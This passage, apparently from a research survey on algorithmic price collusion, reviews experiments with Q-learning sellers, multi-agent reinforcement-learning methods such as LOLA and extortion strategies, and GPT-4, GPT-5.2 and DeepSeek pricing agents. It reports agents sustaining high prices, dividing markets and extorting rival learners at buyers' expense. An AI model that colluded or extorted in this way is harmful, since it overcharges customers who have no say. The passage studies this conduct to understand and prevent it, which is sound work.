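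These replies concern how much the sellers explore before they settle. They don't address what happens afterwards, when neither seller tries anything new and either could miss a profitable deviation forever. The deviation test is supposed to rule this out, but it covers only price cuts that last a single period. Den Boer and colleagues show that two strategies can pass the test without forming an equilibrium or a punishment scheme, and conclude that a proper test would have to check every possible deviation. They checked every deviation for two prices, where a seller with one period of memory has only 16 strategies. With 15 prices it has 15²²⁵, which is more than 10²⁶⁴.

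Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hold one seller's table fixed, which turns the other seller's problem into an ordinary optimisation that a computer can solve exactly without listing every strategy. They confirm that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible plan would earn a seller 17.5% more on average than its current strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using their best possible plan, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

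This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reports that in about half of its most closely studied sessions, both sellers were playing a best response along the path they had settled on. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2%, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considers a single departure followed by a return to the learned strategy, so it would miss plans that keep deviating while the rival reacts. This is plausible, but the training also differed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, which is smaller but still well above 0.2%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the discrepancy comes from the training.

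Their other tests are less decisive. When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response. A rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price can still be part of an equilibrium, though it would be strange for a human cartel to punish a member for charging more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in 89% of pairs, all 225 states eventually lead back to the same price or cycle. They infer that prices return to high levels because of how the states are connected, and would do so after any disturbance. But a well-designed punishment scheme that forgives would also lead back from every state, so the return doesn't show whether the sellers are punishing each other. Nor does the overshooting that Calvano and colleagues emphasise, since two fixed tables can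 take prices along almost any route before they return.

The calculation of the best plan matters more, because a punishment scheme is supposed to make deviation unprofitable. The punishment deters these sellers from a brief price cut but apparently not from a well-planned one. Under the strict definition that Calvano and colleagues borrow from Harrington, this is at best an incomplete form of collusion. Customers pay the high price in the meantime. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the firm has reason to replace its software with a better optimiser, and prices might not stay high after that.

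### Pairing sellers that trained separately

In the experiments described so far, each algorithm set prices against the same opponents it had trained with. Rival firms' algorithms are unlikely to train together. Training in a real market would mean charging random prices for hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm that wanted to avoid this would train its algorithm in a simulation first, and its real competitor would not be in the simulation.

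Calvano and colleagues tried a version of this by breaking up pairs that had settled and matching the sellers with new partners. They switched off exploration but let the sellers keep updating their tables. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

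Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, separated the two effects. They first froze the tables, so that each seller used only what it had learned in training. The market was close to the standard one, with 20 prices and several cost levels, and the sellers had reached a Δ of 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners. When paired with sellers from sessions that differed only in their random seed, they played close to the competitive equilibrium on average. Running the frozen sellers for longer did not restore collusion. If the new rival also had a different cost, Δ fell by 72% on average, and the seller with the lower cost got most of what remained.

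The explanation seems to be that each seller had adapted to one particular partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs of sellers that settled on the same high price, but whose prices followed quite different paths after a price cut. A seller from the first pair and one from the second have therefore learned the same high price but different responses to other prices, and other prices nearly always occur at the start of a new pairing.

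Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this in a larger test with 2,000 random matches. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If two sellers both charged the price corresponding to this index, Δ would be about 0.22, close to what Calvano and colleagues saw right after re-matching. In all three experiments, at most about a quarter of the collusive gain survived when a trained seller met an equally trained seller it had not trained with and that had the same costs. These sellers still shared the same algorithm, price grid and market. Firms that bought different software would have less in common, so their frozen sellers would probably keep no more of the gain.

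Retraining largely undoes this. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the tables update again, without exploration, Δ returned to a fairly high level. In pairings with different costs, each seller's own share of the possible gain rose to between 0.65 and 0.88. Eschenbaum and colleagues think retraining takes too long to be feasible in a real market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the original re-matching experiment as showing that retraining takes tens of thousands of periods, during which the firms sell at real prices and forgo profit.

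Eschenbaum and colleagues limited each seller's memory to its own last price, leaving out its rival's. At some cost levels, mainly the higher ones, prices still rose to high levels in training and barely changed when the sellers were paired with new partners. Because the sellers had fewer states to react to, they had to learn simpler patterns that were less specific to one partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the danger may lie in firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms, for instance through a shared industry understanding of what works best.

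This is a useful warning, but the mechanism differs from the one in the deviation test, because a seller that can't see its rival's price cannot directly punish a cut. The high prices may instead result from a failure to learn that happens to carry over well to a new market. Prices also fell when the sellers kept learning in the new market, so firms would have to stop the software from learning to keep the full benefit.

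### Other learning algorithms

All these results come from Q-learning with a table, an old and simple method. Bichler and colleagues did not include this method among the seven standard learners in their round robin. Each pair of learners started from scratch and learned together, so the experiment tests different combinations of algorithms but not pairs of learners that had trained separately. The products were identical, and the learners chose from 21 prices between 0.10, the unit cost, and 0.36. Each combination ran ten times.

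Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that, like Q-learning, aims at long-run reward rather than immediate profit. It moved to the competitive region in five of its seven pairings, including the one against a copy of itself. Bichler and colleagues report that PPO also moves toward the competitive price when products are differentiated. Aiming at long-run reward is therefore not enough to produce high prices. Identical products can't fully explain PPO's competitive pricing, since the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues kept Δ above 0.77 with identical products.

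PPO's two exceptions were its pairings with UCB, which ended at a price index of 0.25, and with weighted fictitious play, which ended at 0.46. The index runs from 0, the unit cost, to 1, the highest price allowed. Weighted fictitious play predicts the rival's price from the rival's recent prices and sets the most profitable price in response.

Two copies of UCB ended at 0.93. UCB is a deterministic bandit learner, so *The Illusion of Collusion* probably explains why. If two copies start out alike and receive the same profits, they charge the same price every time. Neither ever observes what undercutting would earn, so the highest matching price looks best to both. Mixing algorithms clearly helps customers here. Of the seven markets that included UCB, five became competitive. The other two were self-play and the pairing with PPO, and the PPO pairing stayed far below 0.93.

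The round robin also supports Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's finding on counterfactual profits. Three of the seven learners use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. When two of these met, the market became competitive within the first 10,000 periods. Markets with only one of them took a median of 50,000 periods, and learners that saw only their own results needed between 100,000 and 10 million.

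### What a period means for a shop

The table converts some of these numbers into time for a shop that changes its prices around the clock.

| Process | Periods | One price per hour | One price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners settle on high prices (Calvano and colleagues, average at the midpoint of their settings) | 850,000 | 97 years | 1.6 years |
| Re-matched Q-learners recover (illustrative figure for "tens of thousands") | 40,000 | 4.6 years | 28 days |
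| Two learners that use counterfactual profits become competitive (Bichler and colleagues) | up to 10,000 | up to 1.1 years | up to 7 days |
| Bandit learners become competitive (Bichler and colleagues) | 100,000 to 10 million | 11 to 1,140 years | 69 days to 19 years |

Based on the hourly column, a hardware store's Q-learner is very unlikely to discover collusion by trial and error on real customers. The column for prices that change every minute makes this look more feasible, but it probably overstates how fast the algorithms would learn. In the simulations, they observe the exact average demand at the chosen prices in every period. A store that sells twelve drills a day would learn almost nothing from most minutes, and its costs and competitors would change long before the Q-learner had filled in its table of values.

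Customers can overpay while slow algorithms are still learning. If two sellers in the market of Bichler and colleagues priced at random, the lower of their prices would have an average index of about 0.33. A bandit learner that needs ten years to become competitive would spend much of that time experimenting at customers' expense. Calvano and colleagues likewise found that, well before their sellers had settled, profits began to rise above the level that random exploration explains.

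Simulation removes the delay, since a full training session for a pair of Q-learners takes a few seconds of computing time. But Q-learners trained independently would again face unfamiliar rivals in the real market. Collusion would then depend on further learning there, and therefore on how quickly the market generates data. Calvano and colleagues point to financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days or even hours, although their demand model does not apply there. They also expect that algorithms that update many similar prices at once could learn faster than those that update a table one cell at a time.

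## Cooperation between separately trained reinforcement-learning agents

Economists who study how pricing algorithms reach high prices mostly want to prevent it. Many computer scientists, by contrast, want agents that pursue their own rewards to cooperate, including with agents that someone else has trained. Their methods matter here because two sellers who keep prices high are also cooperating.

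### A dilemma with an outsider who pays

Suppose each of the two hardware stores can charge only a high or a low price. The table shows what the stores and their buyers get in each period.

| | Store B charges high | Store B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Store A charges high** | A 5, B 5, buyers 2 | A 1, B 7, buyers 5 |
| **Store A charges low** | A 7, B 1, buyers 5 | A 3, B 3, buyers 8 |

A store that sets a high price loses 2, gives its rival 4 and takes 3 from the buyers, whatever the other store does. Each store therefore earns more in any single period by setting a low price, but both earn more when both prices are high (5 each) than when both are low (3 each). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation, which here means two high prices, must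 be better for a player than mutual defection (5 against 3), being exploited (5 against 1) and taking turns at exploiting each other (5 against an average of 4). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed (7 is more than 5) or fear (3 is more than 1). The stores' game meets every condition and contains both motives, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

When both stores switch from low to high prices, they gain 4 between them, but the buyers, who make no moves, lose 6. The total for stores and buyers falls from 14 to 12, so high prices are better for the stores but worse for the whole group.

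None of the games described below includes a user who is harmed when the learning agents cooperate, so any conclusion about collusion is an inference. The closest equivalent is the prey in a hunting game. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), for example, calls mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma socially optimal, which is true only if the two players are the only ones affected.

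A learner that sees only the players' moves and its own reward will learn the same thing whether or not its moves also hurt a buyer who isn't a player. The repeated prisoner's dilemmas below have the same payoffs as the stores' game, in different units, so one can convert their results into profits. The buyers' share is then 17 minus 1.5 times the stores' combined profit. It is much less certain that the results apply to markets with many possible prices, unequal costs and unknown demand.

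### When independent learners defect

Leibo and colleagues studied what they call sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating takes a course of action instead of a single choice. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves more apples for the one that fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and a capture is worth more if both are nearby. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of action values with a neural network.

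After 40 million steps of training, the Gathering agents fired at each other often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. The wolves hunted together more when joint captures brought a larger reward. How much independent learners defect therefore depends on the environment.

Whether agents cooperate also depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a rival takes skill, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together does. Pricing seems closer to Wolfpack. A store can learn to charge a low price without paying much attention to its rival, but punishing price cuts and then returning to a high price takes some skill. If the analogy holds, more capable software might be more prone to collude.

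Such analogies have limits. More patient agents, which gave more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games, whereas patience makes collusion easier to sustain in a pricing game. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later, while a price cut raises profit immediately.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides more direct evidence of defection. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents they call naive learners. Each learner's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A naive learner repeatedly adjusts these probabilities in the direction that most increases its own expected reward, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Across 50 training runs, the agents ended up almost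 always defecting. In the stores' units, each agent earned 3.04 and the buyers kept 7.88.

The stores' payoffs help explain why. Charging a high price lowers a store's payoff by 2 now, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the rival much more likely to charge a high price in the next period. At the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, the increase has to be about 52 percentage points. A rival with a random starting policy is, on average, no more likely to charge a high price after the store does. Both stores therefore learn to cut their prices before either has learned to reciprocate.

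The Q-learners in the study by Calvano and colleagues also treated their rivals as part of the environment, yet they reached high prices. The learning rule probably accounts for much of the difference. PPO adjusts its policy step by step toward higher reward, as the naive learners do, and it also reached the competitive region in most of the pairings that Bichler and colleagues tried.

### Learning to shape a rival

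Foerster and colleagues proposed a learner that takes into account that its opponent is learning too. They call the method learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected discounted rewards. Agent 1 updates its parameters by

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \alpha\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

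where α is the size of agent 1's learning step and η the size it assumes for agent 2. Without the last term, this is the naive learner. The last term combines two quantities: how much agent 1 would gain from a given change in agent 2's policy, and how agent 1's own parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 will learn. A store that uses LOLA is thus drawn towards behaviour that teaches its rival to charge more.

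Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The share of agents playing it was 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection. A store that undercuts a tit-for-tat rival for one period gains 2 in that period and loses 4 in the next, so LOLA's high prices would be collusion even under the strict definition that Calvano and colleagues prefer.

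The next table converts another of the paper's experiments into the stores' units. The buyers' column is not part of the original game.

| Learners | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A naive, B naive | 3.02 | 3.02 | 7.94 |
| A LOLA, B naive | 4.44 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| A LOLA, B LOLA | 4.92 | 4.92 | 2.24 |

A store earns more with LOLA whichever learner its rival uses, so it could adopt the method for its own benefit without any understanding between the firms. When one store switches to LOLA, even a rival that keeps the naive learner gains, and the buyers lose almost half of what they had. LOLA also did best on average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against several other learning algorithms, including a Q-learner, so its influence isn't limited to copies of itself.

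To calculate the last term, however, agent 1 must know agent 2's parameters, its reward function, and how it learns. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by having each agent estimate the other's parameters from its past moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, where an agent earns one point for picking up any coin and loses two when the other agent picks up a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. A store could similarly estimate how a rival responds from its past prices, which are often public, but it would also need to estimate the rival's costs and guess how the rival's software learns.

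LOLA assumes that the opponent is naive, which is also wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", meaning that each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *COLA* replaces the assumption with a consistent one. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor that blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

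LOLA agents learn alongside the opponent they are designed to influence. Agents that first meet after training may fail to cooperate, even if they are all disposed to cooperate.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why separately trained agents can fail to coordinate. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together learn to pull the same one of the nine, and it doesn't matter which. If one of them is then paired with an agent that has learned to pull a different one of the nine, both get nothing. Two agents that choose at random among the nine average only 0.11, so separately trained agents do better by pulling the tenth, the only lever they can tell apart from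 the others.

Something similar happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colours and numbers. Agents that train together develop private meanings for these hints. One agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design, and then paired the agents with each other.

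| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading method at the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, relabels the colours at random for each player during training, so an agent cannot rely on its partner giving a particular colour a special meaning. The extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, encourages agents to base their moves on facts about the cards. The self-play scores are almost identical, so one could not tell from them that SAD agents were nearly useless to partners they had not trained with.

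Other-Play worked almost perfectly for the simplest networks but less well as the networks became more complex and found different strategies. This fits Eschenbaum and colleagues' pricing experiment, in which sellers with less memory kept more of their high prices when they met new rivals.

Training can also remove conventions altogether, though this can lower self-play scores. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, while agents trained with the paper's new method scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. When the new agents played with a different kind of bot, their score dropped to 13.10, though some of that drop may reflect the bot's weakness. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses a stricter test than pairing agents from separate runs of one method. It pairs Other-Play agents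 that differ in network type and other implementation details.

Prices are less arbitrary than levers or colour hints. Any seller can work out that a high price is the cooperative one, and a round number or the highest permitted price might stand out as the tenth lever does. Agents have more room to develop private conventions for responding to a price cut, and these responses did differ between the pairs of Q-learners that Eschenbaum and colleagues compared.

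### Cooperating by incompatible norms

Unlike Hanabi players, agents with partly conflicting interests may also disagree about which form of cooperation is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them. One of the paper's games has two cooperative outcomes, B and S. If both agents choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. B gives the higher total and S the more equal split, so either is defensible, but if the agents insist on different principles and choose differently, both get nothing.

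Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat based on a specified idea of fairness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two games with competing ideas of fairness, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same idea of fairness and sharply when they had different ones.

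Separately trained agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with two prices, but re-matched Q-learners choosing among 15 prices lost most of their collusive gain. The number of prices helps explain the difference. With 15 prices, stores can disagree about which high price to charge. A store with lower costs would prefer a lower common price, because it earns more on each extra sale. This disagreement cannot arise when there is only one high price, so the two-price game makes collusion between separately trained agents look easier than it would be in most markets.

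Disagreement about what is fair can also lead agents to punish each other. In the paper's modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt at a fairer split for defection and retaliated. Two stores with different ideas of a reasonable high price could start a price war in the same way, which would protect their buyers.

Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each agent a set of acceptable norms. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different norm, it picked again from its set instead of punishing. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited, since a partner that accepts only one norm will always get it. Firms would therefore have some reason to make their agents inflexible, at the risk of losing the collusive profit altogether. The experiments also assume that each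 agent knows the other's rewards. A store that doesn't know its rival's costs would find it harder to recognise a norm.

### Learning from a varied pool of partners

LOLA requires inside knowledge of the opponent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does not. Its learning-aware agents see a long history that spans several games, so they can detect how an opponent changes from one game to the next. Training rewards an agent for its results over the whole history, so the agent can earn more reward by influencing what its opponent learns. Naive agents see only the current game and update their policies after each batch of games.

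Learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive ones. An extortion strategy, as William Press and Freeman Dyson defined it in 2012, makes cooperation the other player's best option but gives most of the benefit to the player using it. Suppose store A always matches store B's low prices but matches its high prices only three times in four. Each high price costs B 2 but brings it an average of 3 in the next period, so a patient B learns to always charge high prices. A then earns 5.5 per period, B earns 4, and the buyers are left with 2.75.

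Two stores that both do this cannot keep their prices high for long, because each follows the other's high price only three times in four. But since each store's rival now responds to high prices, a patient store gains by following more often. If both keep doing so, they arrive at tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues found the same progression in training, where agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

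Learning-aware agents had to train with both naive learners and each other to learn to cooperate. In a mixed pool, they came to cooperate with each other even when they started out always defecting. In a pool of learning-aware agents alone, they could not escape mutual defection. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents in such a pool no longer observe others learning, so they get no evidence that their behaviour influences others. The same account explains LOLA's success. LOLA imagines a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy, and if it looks only a few learning steps ahead, this imagined opponent stays close to the real one. When LOLA looked many steps ahead, both agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

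The pattern held when neural networks replaced the five-number policies, even though nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced. Agents trained with two simpler learning rules, one of them an earlier method called M-FOS, defected in the same mixed pool. When the new agents trained against M-FOS agents, they steered them towards cooperation. High prices might therefore be possible even if the two firms use different algorithms.

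Meulemans and colleagues also tested a simplified version of CleanUp, a game that other researchers have since used with language models. Two agents eat apples that grow faster when someone cleans a river, and each does better if the other does the cleaning. They can also zap each other, which freezes the target temporarily. Agents trained with the new method in a mixed pool zapped less, shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more reward than those trained with the earlier rules. This task is richer than choosing between two moves, but the results come from only five training runs.

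Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) simplified the training further in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using no separate naive learners and no histories that spanned several games. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with five random cooperation probabilities. The agent received no label for its opponent and had to infer from the moves which kind it faced.

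Over ten random seeds, agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues got this result both with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with a method they developed. Their method trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves that do best in the simulation. After initial training on 200,000 games between random fixed opponents, it took another 30 phases of 20,000 games each, or 60 million rounds.

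Two changes to the design led to mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against other learning agents, so they had no reason to learn to recognise different opponents. In the other, they received a description of each fixed opponent and a signal that identified other learners, so they did not need to work out from the moves which opponent they were facing.

Weis and colleagues built the agents up in stages to trace the mechanism. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to find the best reply to each within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it. The A2C version of the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, or 5.5 in the stores' units, which is more than the 5 from mutual cooperation. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, which pushed both towards cooperation. Each agent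 is open to extortion because it adapts to its opponent within a game as a naive learner would, and between games it learns to exploit the same weakness in others.

The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Over five random starts, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues had searched for the A2C settings that performed best, so a firm that used ordinary settings might see less cooperation. Every game lasts exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues think is acceptable for their small networks, but more capable agents might reason backwards from the known end and defect throughout.

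### Which conditions competing firms would meet

The strongest LOLA results require access to the parameters of the rival's agent, which a firm would not normally have. The newer methods need only a record of past moves and the agent's own rewards. An online store has both if its rival's prices are public and not hidden behind personal discounts.

Firms could easily meet the condition of varied partners without intending to collude. A vendor that wants its pricing software to work in many markets has good reason to train it in simulation against many kinds of rivals, including simple ones that follow a fixed rule. Such variety also pushed the agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment away from defection. Those agents defected when they had an exact description of each opponent, which firms usually wouldn't have. Making firms disclose their algorithms would not necessarily lower prices, because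 the agents in the experiment had this information throughout their training. Agents that had already learned to infer a rival's behaviour might use the disclosure to cooperate sooner.

The other half of the pool is harder to reproduce because it consists of learning agents that train alongside each other, but a firm can use a copy of its own agent in place of its competitor's. Meulemans and colleagues report that extortion also turns into cooperation when a learning-aware agent plays against itself. Each firm could therefore produce a cooperative agent on its own.

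Researchers don't yet know what would happen when the two agents met. In both papers, the cooperating agents had trained in the same pool. The results of Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents from different pools would probably cooperate in a game with two prices. Hanabi and the re-matched Q-learners give reason to doubt that they would cooperate in a more complex market. But training against varied partners might make agents less dependent on private conventions.

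If such agents cooperated with strangers, they could do it much faster than Q-learners. They adapt to an opponent within a game of 100 rounds, which would take about four days for a store that changes its price every hour. Slow learning in the real market would then no longer protect customers. To test this, researchers could train agents with different costs and software in separate pools in the standard test market, then measure what buyers pay when agents from different pools first meet.

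## Rival sellers that run the same language model

A firm can describe its business to a language model in ordinary English and get a sensible price within seconds. A Q-learner first needs hundreds of thousands of practice periods, which is the main practical obstacle to using one. Because language models avoid this obstacle, it matters a great deal whether language models, too, keep prices high.

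### How a language model sets prices

Most later experiments copy the agent that Fish and colleagues built. In every period, a program sends the model a long prompt. The prompt opens with a fixed instruction to maximise the firm's long-run profit, then gives the unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It then lists the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices for the last 100 periods. The model has no memory between prompts, so each one also includes two short files, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote the period before. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and one price.

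None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The agent can "learn" to cooperate only by adapting to the price history and its own notes, or by drawing on its training, which presumably included economics textbooks and accounts of cartels and price wars.

An agent's pricing seems to depend both on what it learns during a run and on what the model knew beforehand. When GPT-4 was the only seller in the market, all 12 runs settled on the monopoly price, but only 6 of 12 did so when the program erased both of the agent's note files after every period, so the agent does adapt within a run. It also starts with knowledge that a Q-learner would have to discover. Before the agents had seen any market data, Fish and colleagues asked them whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and they answered yes in all 20 trials for each instruction tested. Nobody can yet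 trace a model's pricing habits to particular documents, but Fish and colleagues suggest that published research and court cases about collusion might make models more likely to price collusively.

### The effect of harmless-looking instructions

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in the standard test market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They ran it 21 times with each of two instructions. Both were to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting wording" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

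With the undercutting wording, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, and profits corresponded to a collusion index Δ of about 0.55. If both sellers charge 1.69, consumer surplus is about 0.52 per period, compared with 0.72 at the competitive price. The profit wording led to significantly higher prices, some above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

A seller could write either instruction without intending collusion. Agents given the profit wording also knew that lower prices sell more, so the undercutting wording added nothing to what the agents knew. It seems to have affected which knowledge they acted on.

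Fish and colleagues also told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price barely changed, at 1.685 over 12 runs. This is less surprising given that the instruction did not say how much less a later dollar is worth. Even a very patient firm prefers its money sooner, and two sellers need only modest patience to sustain the monopoly price.

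When one agent had the profit wording and the other had the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. This doesn't necessarily give a firm a reason to switch to the undercutting wording. Two agents with the profit wording already earned close to the monopoly profit, and a firm would gain from switching only if it earned more than it had under that arrangement.

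Sellers running GPT-5.2 also overcharged customers, as those running GPT-4 had. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit wording 21 times with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. If both sellers had always charged that price, Δ would have been about 0.89, but their actual profits gave a Δ of only about 0.43. The sellers must often have charged different prices or overshot the monopoly price, so they were worse at sharing a monopoly profit than their average price suggests.

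Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison of wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs each. With the profit wording, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly price in only about 5%. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Both models set higher prices with the profit wording, but only GPT-4 also reached high prices with the undercutting wording.

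The wording of the instructions also mattered in an auction where two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push their bids up to the item's full value. The agents bid almost that much, and kept an average of 0.6% of the value as profit, when they were reminded that higher bids win more often. When they were reminded instead that lower bids mean lower payments, they kept 11.5%, at the auctioneer's expense.

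### Do agents hold prices up to avoid a price war?

A language model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it chose a price, so Fish and colleagues changed the agents' notes and measured how this affected the next price.

The plans from the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues picked three sentences about avoiding a price war, including one that advised against drastic price drops. They then reset finished runs to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights, and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, these sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The agents lost their insights in both cases, so that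 loss cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that the notes influence the next price, but weaker evidence about what keeps prices high, because all the changes took place in the first 13 periods and the reported prices come from the last 50.

Fish and colleagues also looked for rewards and punishments in ordinary price movements. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower with the profit wording and about 0.002 lower with the undercutting wording. They see this as consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other, more strongly under the profit wording.

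Even a seller that never punishes its rival will follow the rival's price down. In this market, when the rival's price falls by 0.10, the most profitable reply falls by about 0.04, roughly four times the response that Fish and colleagues measured with the profit wording. The measured response also looks too weak to deter a price cut. If both sellers charge 1.80, the best one-period cut raises a seller's profit by about 0.037, and a response of the measured size would later take back only about half of that gain. An agent might react more strongly to a large cut than to everyday changes, so a better test would force one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners.

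Garra's results make the punishment explanation less convincing. The DeepSeek agents responded about twice as strongly to their rival's price with the undercutting wording as with the profit wording, yet their prices were lower. If punishment were holding prices up, one would expect stronger responses to go with higher prices.

### Dividing the market

Competitors can also avoid each other by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that could each make two products. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each had a different cheaper product. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and each product sold at

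$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where Q is the total quantity of that product.

In the one-period equilibrium, both firms make both products, each product sells at about 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only the product that costs it less to produce and acts as a monopolist, each product sells at 70 and each firm earns 1,800 per round. Consumer surplus then falls to 67% of its level in the one-period equilibrium.

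Lin and colleagues paired each of six models with itself for 50 rounds. In a GPT-4.1 run that they consider representative, each product ended up with a single seller and consumer surplus fell to about 73% of the competitive level. The agents also divided the market in a run where the two costs were 49 and 50, so they did not need a large cost advantage to specialise. Many of the models divided the market effectively, but only a few restricted output enough to make customers worse off.

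The agents never returned to a product they had stopped making, although doing so would have been profitable at first. If the other firm makes 60 units, a firm with a cost of 50 can add 20 units and earn an extra 200 that round. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. That is possible, but the agents would have behaved the same way if they had given up on a product after poor results and never tried it again. Incomplete exploration was also an alternative explanation for the Q-learners' behavior.

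### What the agent gets to see

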